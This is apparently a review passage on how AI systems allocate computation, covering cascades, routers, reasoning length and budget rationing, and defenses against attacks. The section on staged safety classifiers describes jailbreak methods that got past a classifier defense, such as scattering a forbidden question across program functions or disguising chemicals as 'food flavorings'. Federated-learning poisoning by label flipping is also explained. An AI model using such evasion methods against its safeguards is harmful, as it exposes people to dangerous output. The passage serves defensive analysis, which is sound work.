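A language model passes each token through a stack of layers and normally makes its prediction after the last one. In a method called early exit, engineers add small output units after some earlier layers. If the most probable token at one of these units has a probability above a threshold, the system outputs that token and skips the remaining layers. A few layers may be enough, for example, to predict "York" after "the Statue of Liberty is in New". In 2016 Alex Graves proposed a related method in which networks learn how many steps of computation to take on each input.

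If 40% of tokens leave a 24-layer network after layer 12, the average is $0.4\times12+0.6\times24=19.2$ layers, a saving of 20%. The real saving is smaller because the extra output units use computation and because later tokens draw on every layer's results for earlier tokens, so the system has to fill in the results it skipped. A server that processes many requests together also gains little when one finishes early and the rest continue. If an early layer produces a wrong answer with high confidence, the later layers that might have corrected it never run.

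### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes its doubtful answers to a more expensive one. Suppose the small model costs 1 per case, the large one costs 20, and the system escalates 30% of cases. The average cost is

$$1+0.3\times20=7$$

instead of 20. Because the small model runs on every case, the cascade would cost more than the large model alone if it escalated more than 95% of cases. With a small model that costs 10, the limit falls to 50%.

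Suppose the small model gets 750 of 1,000 cases right and the large model gets 900 right. The 300 escalated cases include 180 of the small model's 250 errors, and the large model gets 240 of these 300 cases right. The small model gets 630 of the other 700 right, so the cascade gets 870 right in total. Compared with using the large model for every case, the cascade is three percentage points less accurate and uses 65% less computation.

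Comparison with a random mix of the two models is a better test of the confidence signal. For the same average cost of 7, a program without the signal could send a random 32% or so of cases to the large model and the rest to the small one. It would get about 797 right, 73 fewer than with the signal.

Real signals are usually weaker than that. Nguyen ranked the answers of three small models to MMLU-Pro exam questions by average log-probability, and sent the lowest-ranked ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, the small models alone got 35.8% right and Claude got 78.7%. The last two columns of this table apply the costs of 1 and 20 to Nguyen's results.

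| Share escalated | Accuracy of the cascade | Average cost | Accuracy of a random mix at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45.3% | 5 | 44.8% |
| 40% | 55.8% | 9 | 53.9% |
| 60% | 65.1% | 13 | 62.9% |
| 80% | 74.1% | 17 | 71.9% |

The cascade is ahead at every level, but never by more than about two points. These small models were wrong on nearly two-thirds of the questions, so the cascade had few correct answers to keep. A cascade would probably gain more on TriviaQA, where the models were right on 55–72% of the questions and log-probability is a better signal.

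The two stages can be different kinds of program. In 2025, Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues described designs in which a metacognitive controller chooses between a fast solver and a slow one. The computation used is calculated the same way as for two language models.

### Routers

A router picks a model before any model runs. In the example, sending 70% of cases to the small model and 30% to the large one uses an average of 6.7 units of compute per case, slightly less than the cascade's 7, because no case needs two answers. But the router has to choose based only on the question.

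Current methods for routing questions to models seem to be severely limited. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the top five differed by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. One of the best methods simply looks up the most similar training questions and picks the model that did best on them. On a benchmark with nine candidate models, the leading routers chose a model with the right answer about 68% of the time. An oracle that chose a correct model whenever there was one would have reached 83%.

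Lu and colleagues found that the routers had mostly learned which models are strong in general. The routers failed on questions that only a few of the models could answer. These questions made up between 9% and 43% of each benchmark but accounted for more than half of the gap to the oracle. Two routers could disagree on up to 70% of their choices and still score about the same, because each got about as many questions right that the other got wrong. Thirteen times as much training data, a larger network to read the questions, and full fine-tuning together added 1.24 points. The researchers suggest giving the router part of a model's attempt as well as the question, which would make it more like a cascade.

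Commercial routers do no better. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in 14 settings on 800 questions covering areas such as coding, mathematics and office work. It compared them with a program that chose at random between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, in proportions that matched each router's cost. No router beat the random program, and the worst was 10.5 points behind. The program had an advantage because the researchers chose two models they knew to be strong, but the routers still did not beat it when it could use only models available to the routers.

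The main reason is that routing can add little when the cheaper model in a pair is almost as accurate as the other. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and 96% cheaper, so sending it every question was already close to the best policy. Most of the routers spread questions over many models that were worse value. Wang and colleagues built their own router, which avoided this mistake and sent harder questions to Opus 5, but it was also no more accurate than the random program.

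Their analysis also shows why sending the hardest questions to the best model can be a poor rule. If two models have abilities $\theta_1>\theta_2$ and a question has difficulty $d$, a standard model from educational testing puts the gain from using the stronger one at

$$\sigma(\theta_1-d)-\sigma(\theta_2-d)$$

$\sigma$ is the same function that turns a probe's reading into a confidence. With $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=0$, the gain is 46 percentage points for a question of difficulty 1, but 4 points for a difficulty of −3 or 5. More computation changes little at either extreme, as with the easy and hopeless questions in the earlier example. In the experiment, escalating the second-hardest fifth of the questions gave an accuracy 6.3 points higher than escalating the hardest fifth. When the cheap model in the pair was much weaker, even a router given each question's true difficulty did worse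 than random routing if it sent the hardest questions to Opus 5, partly because those questions also needed the longest and most expensive answers.

Wang and colleagues consider this a flaw in the usual tests of routers, and propose rewarding routers that send the hardest questions to the strongest model. They argue that users would want the better model to try these questions, but acknowledge that this is a judgment. If the aim is to get the most right answers for the money, the usual tests are correct and difficulty is the wrong basis for choosing a model.

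The two studies reach different estimates of what a perfect router could achieve because they assume different information. Lu and colleagues' oracle uses advance knowledge of which models will succeed on each question, including cases where a weak model is right and a strong one wrong, and it scores 10.6 to 29.4 points above the best routers. Wang and colleagues found that perfect knowledge of difficulty added almost nothing on a good pair of models. Most of the potential gain therefore comes from differences between models that a question's difficulty does not reveal. Some of these differences are luck, but about 93% of the gap remained when Lu and colleagues sampled each answer ten times and took the majority result.

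### How long to reason

Most commercial reasoning models let the customer make the first decision about effort, normally before the question arrives. The tests in *TRIAGE* by Al Nazi and Roy Dipta show the usual kinds of setting. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts a limit on thinking tokens, which they set to either 0 or 24,576, and GPT-5 Mini accepts a level such as "high". The model can still write more for one question than another, but the setting is a fixed policy, like the ten-second rule, unless another program changes it from case to case.

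Developers can instead train a model to choose the length. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on the value of computation:

$$R=\ln\pi(y\mid x,z)-\ln\pi(y\mid x)-\gamma\,l(z)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer $y$, first with the reasoning $z$ and then from the question $x$ alone. The last term subtracts $\gamma$ for each of the $l(z)$ tokens of reasoning. If $\gamma$ were 0.01, raising the probability from 0.2 to 0.8 would outweigh the length penalty for up to $\ln4/0.01\approx139$ tokens of reasoning. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 would outweigh the penalty for only five.

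The model writes four lines of reasoning for each training question. The researchers keep those with above-average rewards, fine-tune the model on them and repeat the process. They compared this with STaR, which keeps any reasoning that leads to a right answer. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model used 146 tokens per question, compared with 215 under STaR, and scored 63.5%, compared with 61.9%. A smaller model used 171 tokens, compared with 223, and scored 50.1%, compared with 47.4%. The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the 23–32% reductions in tokens are clear.

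This controller adds no overhead in use because the habit is in the model's weights. It is less certain that the model adjusts its reasoning length to individual questions. De Sabbata and colleagues found that reasoning was up to half as long on questions that the original model could answer without reasoning. However, their test mixed four datasets, and without reasoning the original model did poorly mainly on mathematics and logic. The model may have learned one length for mathematics and another for general knowledge, and an engineer could set those two lengths by hand.

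Other controllers monitor the reasoning as it develops and decide when to stop it. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (Chu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of these. The researchers interrupted two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, after every 256 tokens as they worked on mathematics problems. At each point, they recorded the answer the model would give immediately and its answers after four separate continuations of 256 more tokens each.

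| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that one continuation corrected | 26.6% | 18.9% |
| Right answers that one continuation spoiled | 1.4% | 1.9% |

On these averages, continuing improves expected accuracy when the current answer's chance of being wrong is above 5% for Qwen3 or 9% for DeepSeek. If token use didn't matter, a controller that stopped at 90% confidence would therefore stop slightly too early on both models.

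Chu and colleagues then gave several controllers a shared budget for 372 problems and counted every token they used against it, including the tokens needed to produce their signals. The baseline, round-robin, gave each problem another 256 tokens in turn. They scored each controller by its average accuracy over the course of the budget. A controller that predicted only whether the current answer was wrong scored 1.8% higher than round-robin on Qwen3 and 1.6% higher on DeepSeek, in relative terms. Controllers that also predicted whether an error could be corrected did no better on Qwen3, but the best of them added another 0.7% on DeepSeek.

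The computation needed to produce a signal could cancel the gain from using it. One controller judged an answer by whether four parallel lines of reasoning agreed. Counting the computation for the other three lines, without changing any of the controller's decisions, lowered its score on DeepSeek from 0.819 to 0.672, well below round-robin's 0.813. Using a separate model to grade each reasoning step also did much worse than round-robin. The useful signals were by-products of work already under way, such as whether the answer had stayed the same at the last few checkpoints.

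Larger gains were possible in principle. With perfect knowledge of the future, the best schedule for groups of four problems beat round-robin by 7% on Qwen3 and 12% on DeepSeek. A schedule that knew only the exact result of each next step did far worse than the best one, scoring 0.820 against 0.902 on Qwen3. Like Hay and colleagues' myopic controller, it failed to plan beyond the next step, which suggests that better planning could help as well as better signals. The audit shows that a controller can predict errors fairly well and still barely outperform equal allocation. But it tested only simple controllers that considered just the next step, so it doesn't rule out better results from adaptive reasoning.

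### Rationing a shared budget

An agent with a list of tasks has to decide which to attempt before it starts any of them. *TRIAGE* tested this with 20 models in 30 configurations, on competition mathematics, graduate science, programming and difficult expert questions. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta first had each model attempt every problem, and recorded how many tokens it used and whether its answer was correct. They then showed the model about 30 problems at a time, with a limit of half the total tokens it had used on them. The model had to list the problems it would attempt, in order, and assign a number of tokens to each.

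They scored the plan against the recorded solutions:

$$\eta=\frac{V_{\text{plan}}-V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{oracle}}-V_{\text{random}}}$$

$V$ is the number of problems solved within the budget. A score of 0 matches a random order, and 1 matches a planner with perfect knowledge of which problems the model had solved and how many tokens each took. Under the advisory rule, each attempted problem uses its recorded number of tokens, regardless of its allocation. Under the binding rule, a problem earns a point only if its allocation is at least the recorded number, and the whole allocation is subtracted from the budget either way.

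Suppose a model can solve three problems that take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, and the budget is 3,000. It plans to do the shortest first with 900 tokens and the next with 2,100. Under the advisory rule, it solves both, which matches the oracle and scores 1. Under the binding rule, it fails the first problem because the allocation is 100 tokens too small, and solves only the second. Random orders solve 1.33 problems on average, so the score is $(1-1.33)/(2-1.33)=-0.5$. If both allocations had been slightly too small, the model would have solved neither problem and scored −2.

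Average efficiency across the real tests was 0.10 under the advisory rule and −0.60 under the binding one. The random baseline uses the advisory rule in both cases, so it never depends on estimates of how many tokens a problem needs. A model that chooses problems sensibly but estimates their token needs poorly can therefore score far below the baseline under the binding rule, and the negative average does not mean that the models choose problems worse than chance.

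The estimates were poor, though. In one set of half-budget plans, 80% of the chosen problems received too few tokens, typically about a quarter of what they needed. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta rescored these plans, keeping the problems, order and budget the same but changing the allocations.

| Allocation | Average efficiency |
|---|---|
| The model's own, binding | −0.57 |
| Equal shares, binding | −0.13 |
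| Recorded need plus 20%, binding | 0.12 |
| Advisory rule | 0.21 |

Dividing the budget equally, which requires no judgment about the problems, was much better than following the models' own numbers.

The binding rule also assumes that a model with fewer tokens would have written the same solution and run out, but it might instead take a shorter route. When the researchers told GLM 5.1 its allocation for each problem and had it try again, it got 17.1% of the problems right, up from 8.8%, but only 16% of its answers stayed within the allocation. In a small trial, three models could revise their plans after each problem, and replanning used three times as many tokens on average as solving the problems. TRIAGE's models include Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best, so its scores may not carry over to newer models.

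Training can improve rationing. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on sets of three mathematics problems with one shared limit of 1,024 tokens. Before each problem, the model predicts a cost level (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more) or skips the problem. During reinforcement learning, it earns a point for a problem only if the answer is right and its length matches the prediction. These are the scores out of 3 on papers that put harder problems first:

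| | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Full training | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.13 |
| Training without cost levels | 0.68 | 1.19 | Not reported |

The trained model leads by 0.49 points even with 4,096 tokens, when there is little need to ration, so much of its advantage must come from answering individual problems better. The lead grows to 0.78 points with 512 tokens, which is consistent with better use of a tight budget. Predicting token use helped only at the tighter limit; at the limit used in training, a model rewarded only for correct answers did slightly better. Zhao and colleagues report that predicted and actual levels of token use matched 87–92% of the time, but the model controls the length of its answers, so it can make its predictions come true.

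A model with good estimates still has to weigh them correctly. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) offered models a more expensive method of prediction at varying prices, for use over varying numbers of future rounds. Small networks trained only on the resulting payoff learned to buy the method at nearly the right times. When language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answered immediately, the price had little effect on their choices, even if the prompt stated how much the method would gain per round. Three of these language models weighed the gain against the price properly when they could reason first, but that reasoning itself uses computation.

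### Generating many answers and checking them

Another approach allocates no computation in advance. The system generates an answer, checks it, and tries again until one passes. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe generating and verifying as the dominant design and propose adding a monitoring stage before it. They cite a finding by Luo and colleagues that a poor opening lowers a model's performance by nearly 20% and that later checking rarely recovers the loss. Oh and Gobet report no experiments of their own, so they have not tested whether monitoring first helps.

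The rival approach works well when checking is reliable, as it is for a mathematical proof in a formal language. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of being right, the system needs $1/p$ attempts on average. It therefore makes few attempts on easy questions and more on hard ones, without predicting which are which. The next table uses the easy, medium and hopeless questions from the earlier example. The imperfect checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones.

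| Questions | Chance of being right | Attempts with a perfect checker | Attempts with an imperfect checker | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 99% |
| Medium | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 93% |
| Hopeless | 0.05 | 20 | 7 | 32% |

An imperfect checker stops sooner on questions the model cannot answer, usually because it accepts a wrong answer. Generating more attempts does not help, because each one is another chance to accept a mistake. Checking is a form of monitoring, and a model that checks its own work is subject to the self-preference that Yang and colleagues measured. Repeated attempts also may not be independent, since a model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will keep repeating the error.

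A system with a perfect checker still has to decide when to give up on a question. For example, a set of ten easy questions, six medium ones and four hopeless ones would take about 100 attempts, 80 of them on the hopeless four. A planner that could identify those four in advance and skip them would solve the other 16 in about 20 attempts. A fixed limit of three attempts per question would also solve about 16, in about 31 attempts, without any prediction. Advance allocation would therefore save at most about 11 attempts compared with the fixed limit, and it reduces total computation only if making the predictions takes less computation than those attempts.

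## Rejecting hostile inputs and corrupted training updates

The controllers described so far deal with questions that happen to be hard, but a system may also face attackers who try to make it fail. Chuprov and colleagues expect metacognition to help here too, because a system that monitors itself could recognize unfamiliar inputs, faults in its own processing and data from malicious sources. It could then reject suspect inputs and data or check them more carefully.

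Attacks are usually rare, so rejecting every suspicious request can block many more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose 10 of 100,000 requests are attacks, and a monitor flags all 10 along with 1% of the harmless requests. If the system refuses everything flagged, it blocks about 1,000 harmless requests to stop 10 attacks. If it instead sends the flagged requests to a slower and more accurate check, it needs that check for only about 1% of its traffic.

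### Abstaining on adversarial inputs

Theoretical results are mixed on whether a system can reliably reject hostile inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a hopeful result in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020). The attacker can submit any inputs, but the system sees a whole unlabeled batch before it decides which to reject. It looks for other classifiers that fit the training data but disagree with its own on many of the new inputs, and abstains where they disagree. For example, if the training data contains only numbers from 0 to 10, many rules that agree on that range will disagree about 50, so if an attacker submits many numbers near 50, the system will reject them. The system makes few errors on the inputs it answers and rejects few ordinary ones, provided that the right rule belongs to a simple enough class. Large neural networks are too flexible for this guarantee to be of much practical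 use.

An adversarial example is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, with a small change that makes a classifier give the wrong label. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) considers a detector that is fixed before the attack. The detector is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon$ on a photograph if it labels the original correctly and, for every version altered by at most $\epsilon$, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector could build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust to changes of up to $\epsilon/2$.

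The classifier receives an image that is at most $\epsilon/2$ from the original. If the detector accepts this image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all the images within $\epsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. Such an image always exists, because the original is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from the original, and the detector never mislabels an image it accepts within that distance, so the classifier's answer is right.

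In their work on relabelling, Shakarian and colleagues found that knowing a label was wrong did not reveal the right one. Here, the nearby images supply the missing information in principle, but the search is intractable when the detector is a neural network.

Tramèr uses the theorem to judge whether published claims are plausible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a detector with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 8/255 in each pixel value would imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255. The best classifier at the time, without extra training data, reached about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough, and later tests broke many of the detectors completely. The claims were not strictly impossible,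 because the implied classifiers would be too slow to run. But researchers don't know how to make classifiers more robust even with unlimited computation. Robustness seems to be limited by training data, and the implied classifiers use no more data than the detectors did.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to changes of $\epsilon/2$ yields an equally slow detector robust to changes of $\epsilon$. Rejecting inputs can therefore double the size of the change a system withstands, although this detector also rejects some unaltered images. The theorem concerns small changes to an input that already has a right label, so it is harder to apply to language models, where an attacker can write an entirely new prompt.

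### Staged safety classifiers

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get forbidden help from a language model, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a defense in which one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's response. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

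Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two ways around this defense. Some attackers broke a question into pieces, such as by scattering it among the functions of a computer program, and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. These tricks also make the model less capable. Two attacks that combined them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

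The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt while the model is still writing. This made the defense harder to evade but used 50% more computation, so they looked for ways to run the new classifier selectively.

| System | Computation relative to the older design | Production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
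| Separate checks of prompt and response | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A serious vulnerability is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

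The last system is a cascade that starts with a linear probe on the protected model's activations for every exchange. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a language model trained as a classifier also scores the exchange, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused about 0.05%. Refusing every exchange the probe escalated would have meant about 110 times as many refusals. Like EDCIM's error rules, the probe raises many false alarms but is useful because of what the system does next.

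A simple calculation shows where the savings come from. If the larger classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about 1/3 and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the two together cost

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+0.10\times1\approx0.43$$

Most of this computation comes from the small classifier, which has to read everything. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no computation, reduces the total to about $0.055\times1=0.055$, roughly an eighth of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

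The final system uses about 40 times less computation than the single classifier, but a factor of three of that reduction comes from a newer classifier and a more efficient pipeline. The researchers also compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published in 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third. The two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Some of these refusals may have been correct, so the figures are upper limits on false refusals.

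The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on computation. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the single classifier's rate they would have found one or two. The test therefore doesn't show that the final system is more robust, only that the large saving in computation did not obviously weaken it. No tester found a universal jailbreak for it, meaning one that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing program found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier cascade, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

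On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe and the classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes, and the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. However, the probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific questions, so its false alarms fall more heavily on people with a legitimate interest in the subject.

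This system is a good working example of what Chuprov and colleagues propose. It uses a signal from inside the model to determine where to spend more computation, it adds little overhead, and testers have tried hard to defeat it. But the probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful, not whether the model's answer is right.

### Routing requests to safer models

A system can send a suspicious request to a model that is less likely to give a harmful answer, instead of blocking it. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested such routers and found that the result depended on what they were compared with. Many models differ in which requests they handle safely, so a router that always picked a safe one would do far better than any single model. The practical test is whether a real router outperforms one carefully chosen model that handles every request.

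Researchers often choose that one model by its results on the test itself, which a developer cannot know in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina therefore added a fairer baseline, the model that did best on the training data. They used 393 requests in seven categories from the HELM Safety benchmark, kept whole categories out of training, and measured the share of requests that led to harmful output. The table gives the averages for groups of 2 to 44 models.

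| Models available | Best single model, chosen with test labels | Single model chosen on training data | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router compares poorly with the model chosen using the test labels, but it beats the fairer baseline, a model a developer could actually have chosen, by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points. With 44 models, that advantage would remove more than a quarter of the harmful output, though this figure comes from a single group of models and five sets of held-out categories. The median difference between the router and the fairer baseline was zero, and in 82% to 91% of cases the router sent every held-out request to the baseline model.

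When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, the router beat even the single model chosen using the test labels. Distribution shift is a particular problem for safety routers because developers want protection from attacks unlike those they have seen.

Always choosing the safest model can mean more refusals of harmless requests. Of the 44 models, the one with the least harmful output refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, and a test that measures only harm would not detect this.

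A router also chooses a model before the agent starts working. In the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack is hidden in the result of a tool that the agent calls. A perfect router would reduce harmful outcomes on this benchmark by at most two percentage points, partly because the safest models were already close to perfect. A check that runs while the model works, like Anthropic's probe, can at least use evidence that did not exist when the request arrived.

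### Averaging updates in federated learning

An attacker can also interfere with a model during training. In federated learning, many clients train one shared model without handing over their data. Several hospitals, for instance, could train a model to read scans while each keeps its patients' scans on its own computers. In every round, a central server sends out the current model, each client trains a copy on its own data and returns an update, and the server combines the updates into a new shared model.

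The standard method, which *FedRDF* (2024) describes, is to average the clients' weights in proportion to the amount of data each one has:

$$W=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D_k}{D}\,W^k$$

Here $W^k$ contains the weights from client $k$, $D_k$ is the size of its dataset and $D$ is the total for all clients.

A single hostile client can shift this average by any amount. Suppose there are 20 clients with equal amounts of data, and 19 of them return a value of 1 for some weight. The attacker can make the average −1 by returning −39, because $(19-39)/20=-1$. Hitting an exact target requires a good guess at the other updates, but the attacker can ruin the model without that guess.

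Flipping labels is a cruder attack. The client trains normally, but on data with the wrong labels, so its model might learn that healthy lungs have pneumonia. In *Towards More Robust Federated Learning with Medical Imaging Model Anomaly Detection* (2024), Korobeinikov, Chuprov and Reznik tested this with chest X-rays divided among ten clients, two of which flipped all their labels. With plain averaging, the average loss rose slightly during training instead of settling at a good value.

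The server then kept a trust score for each client. It grouped the updates by similarity and measured each client's distance from the center of the main group. Scores rose gradually for clients close to the center and fell quickly for distant ones, and the server permanently removed any client whose score fell too low. It identified both hostile clients in every simulation. Average loss fell and average accuracy rose as soon as it removed them.

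Part of that jump may come from how the average was calculated. If the hostile clients' test labels were also flipped, a perfect model would score 0% on their data and 100% on everyone else's, for an average of 80%. Removing the two hostile clients would raise the average to 100% without changing the model. But Korobeinikov and colleagues also measured accuracy for the honest clients alone. It was lower and less stable when the server started removing clients at round 500 rather than round 10, so the attack did harm the shared model.

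### Filters for hostile updates

Most defenses replace the average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates. For example, six honest clients might return 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0, while a seventh client, the attacker, returns −10. The average of the honest values is 1.17.

| Rule | How the server combines the updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Averages all seven | −0.43 |
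| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values, then averages the rest | 1.0 |
| Geometric median | Finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates | 1.0 |
| Krum | Picks the update closest to its nearest neighbors | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum | Averages several updates with the best Krum scores, here five | 1.0 |
| Bulyan | Selects updates with Multi-Krum, then takes a trimmed mean | 1.0 |

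A real update has thousands or millions of numbers. The trimmed mean treats each of them separately, so it may ignore a client's value for one weight and use its value for the next. Krum compares whole updates. As *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) explains, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its nearest neighbors:

$$s(i)=\sum_{j\in N_i}\lVert W^i-W^j\rVert^2$$

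The set $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ nearest neighbors of update $i$, where $n$ is the number of clients and $f$ is the number the server assumes are hostile. With $n=7$ and $f=1$, each update has four neighbors. The update at 1.0 has the lowest score, $0.01+0.01+0.04+0.04=0.10$, and the attacker's score is about 480.

*LiBRA* (2026) sets out the conditions for Krum's guarantee. The server must know an upper limit $f$ on how many of the $n$ clients are hostile, with $n>2f+2$, and the proof assumes that all honest updates come from the same distribution. The first condition is hard to meet because attackers conceal that they are hostile. The second is often false when the clients are hospitals, which have different patients and equipment.

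Comparing whole updates also takes more computation. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), computation grows with the square of the number of clients for methods that compare every pair, but in proportion to that number for a trimmed mean. Twenty clients make a manageable 190 pairs, but 1,000 make almost 500,000.

Other rules use a client's history as well as its current update. The trust score is one example, and another borrows from the PID (proportional–integral–derivative) controllers that engineers use to hold temperatures or speeds steady. If $e_t$ measures how anomalous a client is in round $t$, such as its distance from the other clients, the general formula is

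$$u_t=K_p e_t+K_i\sum_{s\le t}e_s+K_d(e_t-e_{t-1})$$

The first term reflects the current round, the second adds up all the rounds so far, and the third reacts to sudden changes. The constants $K_p$, $K_i$ and $K_d$ weight the terms. A client that is slightly unusual in every round builds up a large second term, while one that turns hostile halfway through training has a large third term. According to InteFL's *Aggregation Strategies*, a guide to software for testing these rules, the server flags a client when its score is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above the mean, and can then exclude it permanently.

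### The retinal image experiment

Chuprov and colleagues used this software, which they call IntelliFL, for the case study in their position paper. Its developers, Korobeinikov, Zatsarenko and colleagues (2026), present it in *InteFL Framework*, where they argue that metacognition should guide the design of federated learning. Four of the developers also co-wrote the position paper.

In the case study, 20 clients trained a neural network to classify retinal scans over 20 rounds. Four hostile clients flipped all their training labels. The researchers compared six rules for combining the updates, each with settings based on theoretical recommendations. The shared model did not reach as low a loss with the trimmed mean and Bulyan as with the other rules, because these two failed to exclude all the hostile clients in some rounds. The model improved fastest with the PID rule. The researchers then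 tested different exclusion thresholds for this rule, and 2.5 standard deviations gave the fastest learning and the most accurate exclusion.

Chuprov and colleagues report these outcomes only in words, so the size of the PID rule's advantage is unclear. They do not report how plain averaging performed on the same data. They also set out to find the rule with the least computational complexity but do not report how much computation the rules used, so the case study doesn't test their claim that a metacognitive controller's benefits can outweigh the resources it uses.

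The comparison with the trimmed mean is also somewhat unfair. That rule isn't designed to identify hostile clients, so its accuracy at excluding them is a poor measure of how well it works. Its higher loss is more relevant evidence against it.

The researchers chose the threshold of 2.5 by comparing results on the same task, knowing which clients were hostile. Bhatti and Vaddina criticize a similar practice, using test labels to choose a single model. A hospital network wouldn't know which members were hostile, so it couldn't tune the threshold this way. A fairer test would fix the threshold in one experiment and measure its performance in another, with different data and a different number of attackers.

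It is also unclear what the 2.5 means. Suppose the 16 honest clients all have a score of 0 and the four hostile ones a score of 1. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the hostile clients are exactly 2 standard deviations above the mean. However much worse their scores become, they stay at 2 as long as they are equal, because they raise the standard deviation along with the mean. In general, a share $p$ of the clients can all be at least $t$ standard deviations above the mean only if

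$$p\le\frac{1}{1+t^2}$$

For $t=2.5$, the limit is 13.8%, or two clients out of 20. With this threshold, the server could never exclude all four hostile clients in the same round, and it could not exclude any of them if their scores were equal. It could start excluding them only if one or two had more extreme scores than the others.

The rule may have avoided this problem in practice. InteFL offers four versions of the PID rule, and two of them calculate the threshold from the clients' distances instead of their PID scores. Scores that accumulate over several rounds can then exceed the threshold for all four clients at once. But 2.5 then no longer indicates how unusual a client's score is, and the best value may depend on how many rounds have passed. Chuprov and colleagues do not specify which version they used.

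Even if the result is reliable for this task, it covers only one dataset and one simple attack, in which the hostile clients flipped every label and did not try to make their updates look normal. An attacker who knows about the filter can try to evade it by keeping each update close to the honest ones.

### Honest clients with unusual data

A distance filter can't distinguish a hostile client from an honest one with unusual data. In the seven-client example, the sixth honest client returned 2.0 and has a Krum score of 3.66, more than 36 times the lowest score. All five robust rules gave 1.0, although the average of the honest updates was 1.17. The rules protected the model from the attacker but lost most of the sixth client's contribution.

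This client might be a hospital that treats many patients with a rare eye disease. Its update points in a different direction because its model has learned something the others haven't. If the server excludes it, the shared model may never learn to recognize the disease. Average accuracy across the other hospitals could still rise, so the usual measure of success would not show the loss. Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge that distance-based defenses can exclude harmless clients and make the model worse, but their case study does not measure how often this happens to clients with unusual data.

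The earlier chest X-ray experiment could not measure it either. Korobeinikov and colleagues divided the images so that every client had data from the same distribution, which they considered suitable for a theoretical test. With data divided this way, anything unusual about an update is good evidence of an attack. InteFL includes datasets that would make a harder test, such as lung images divided by scanner.

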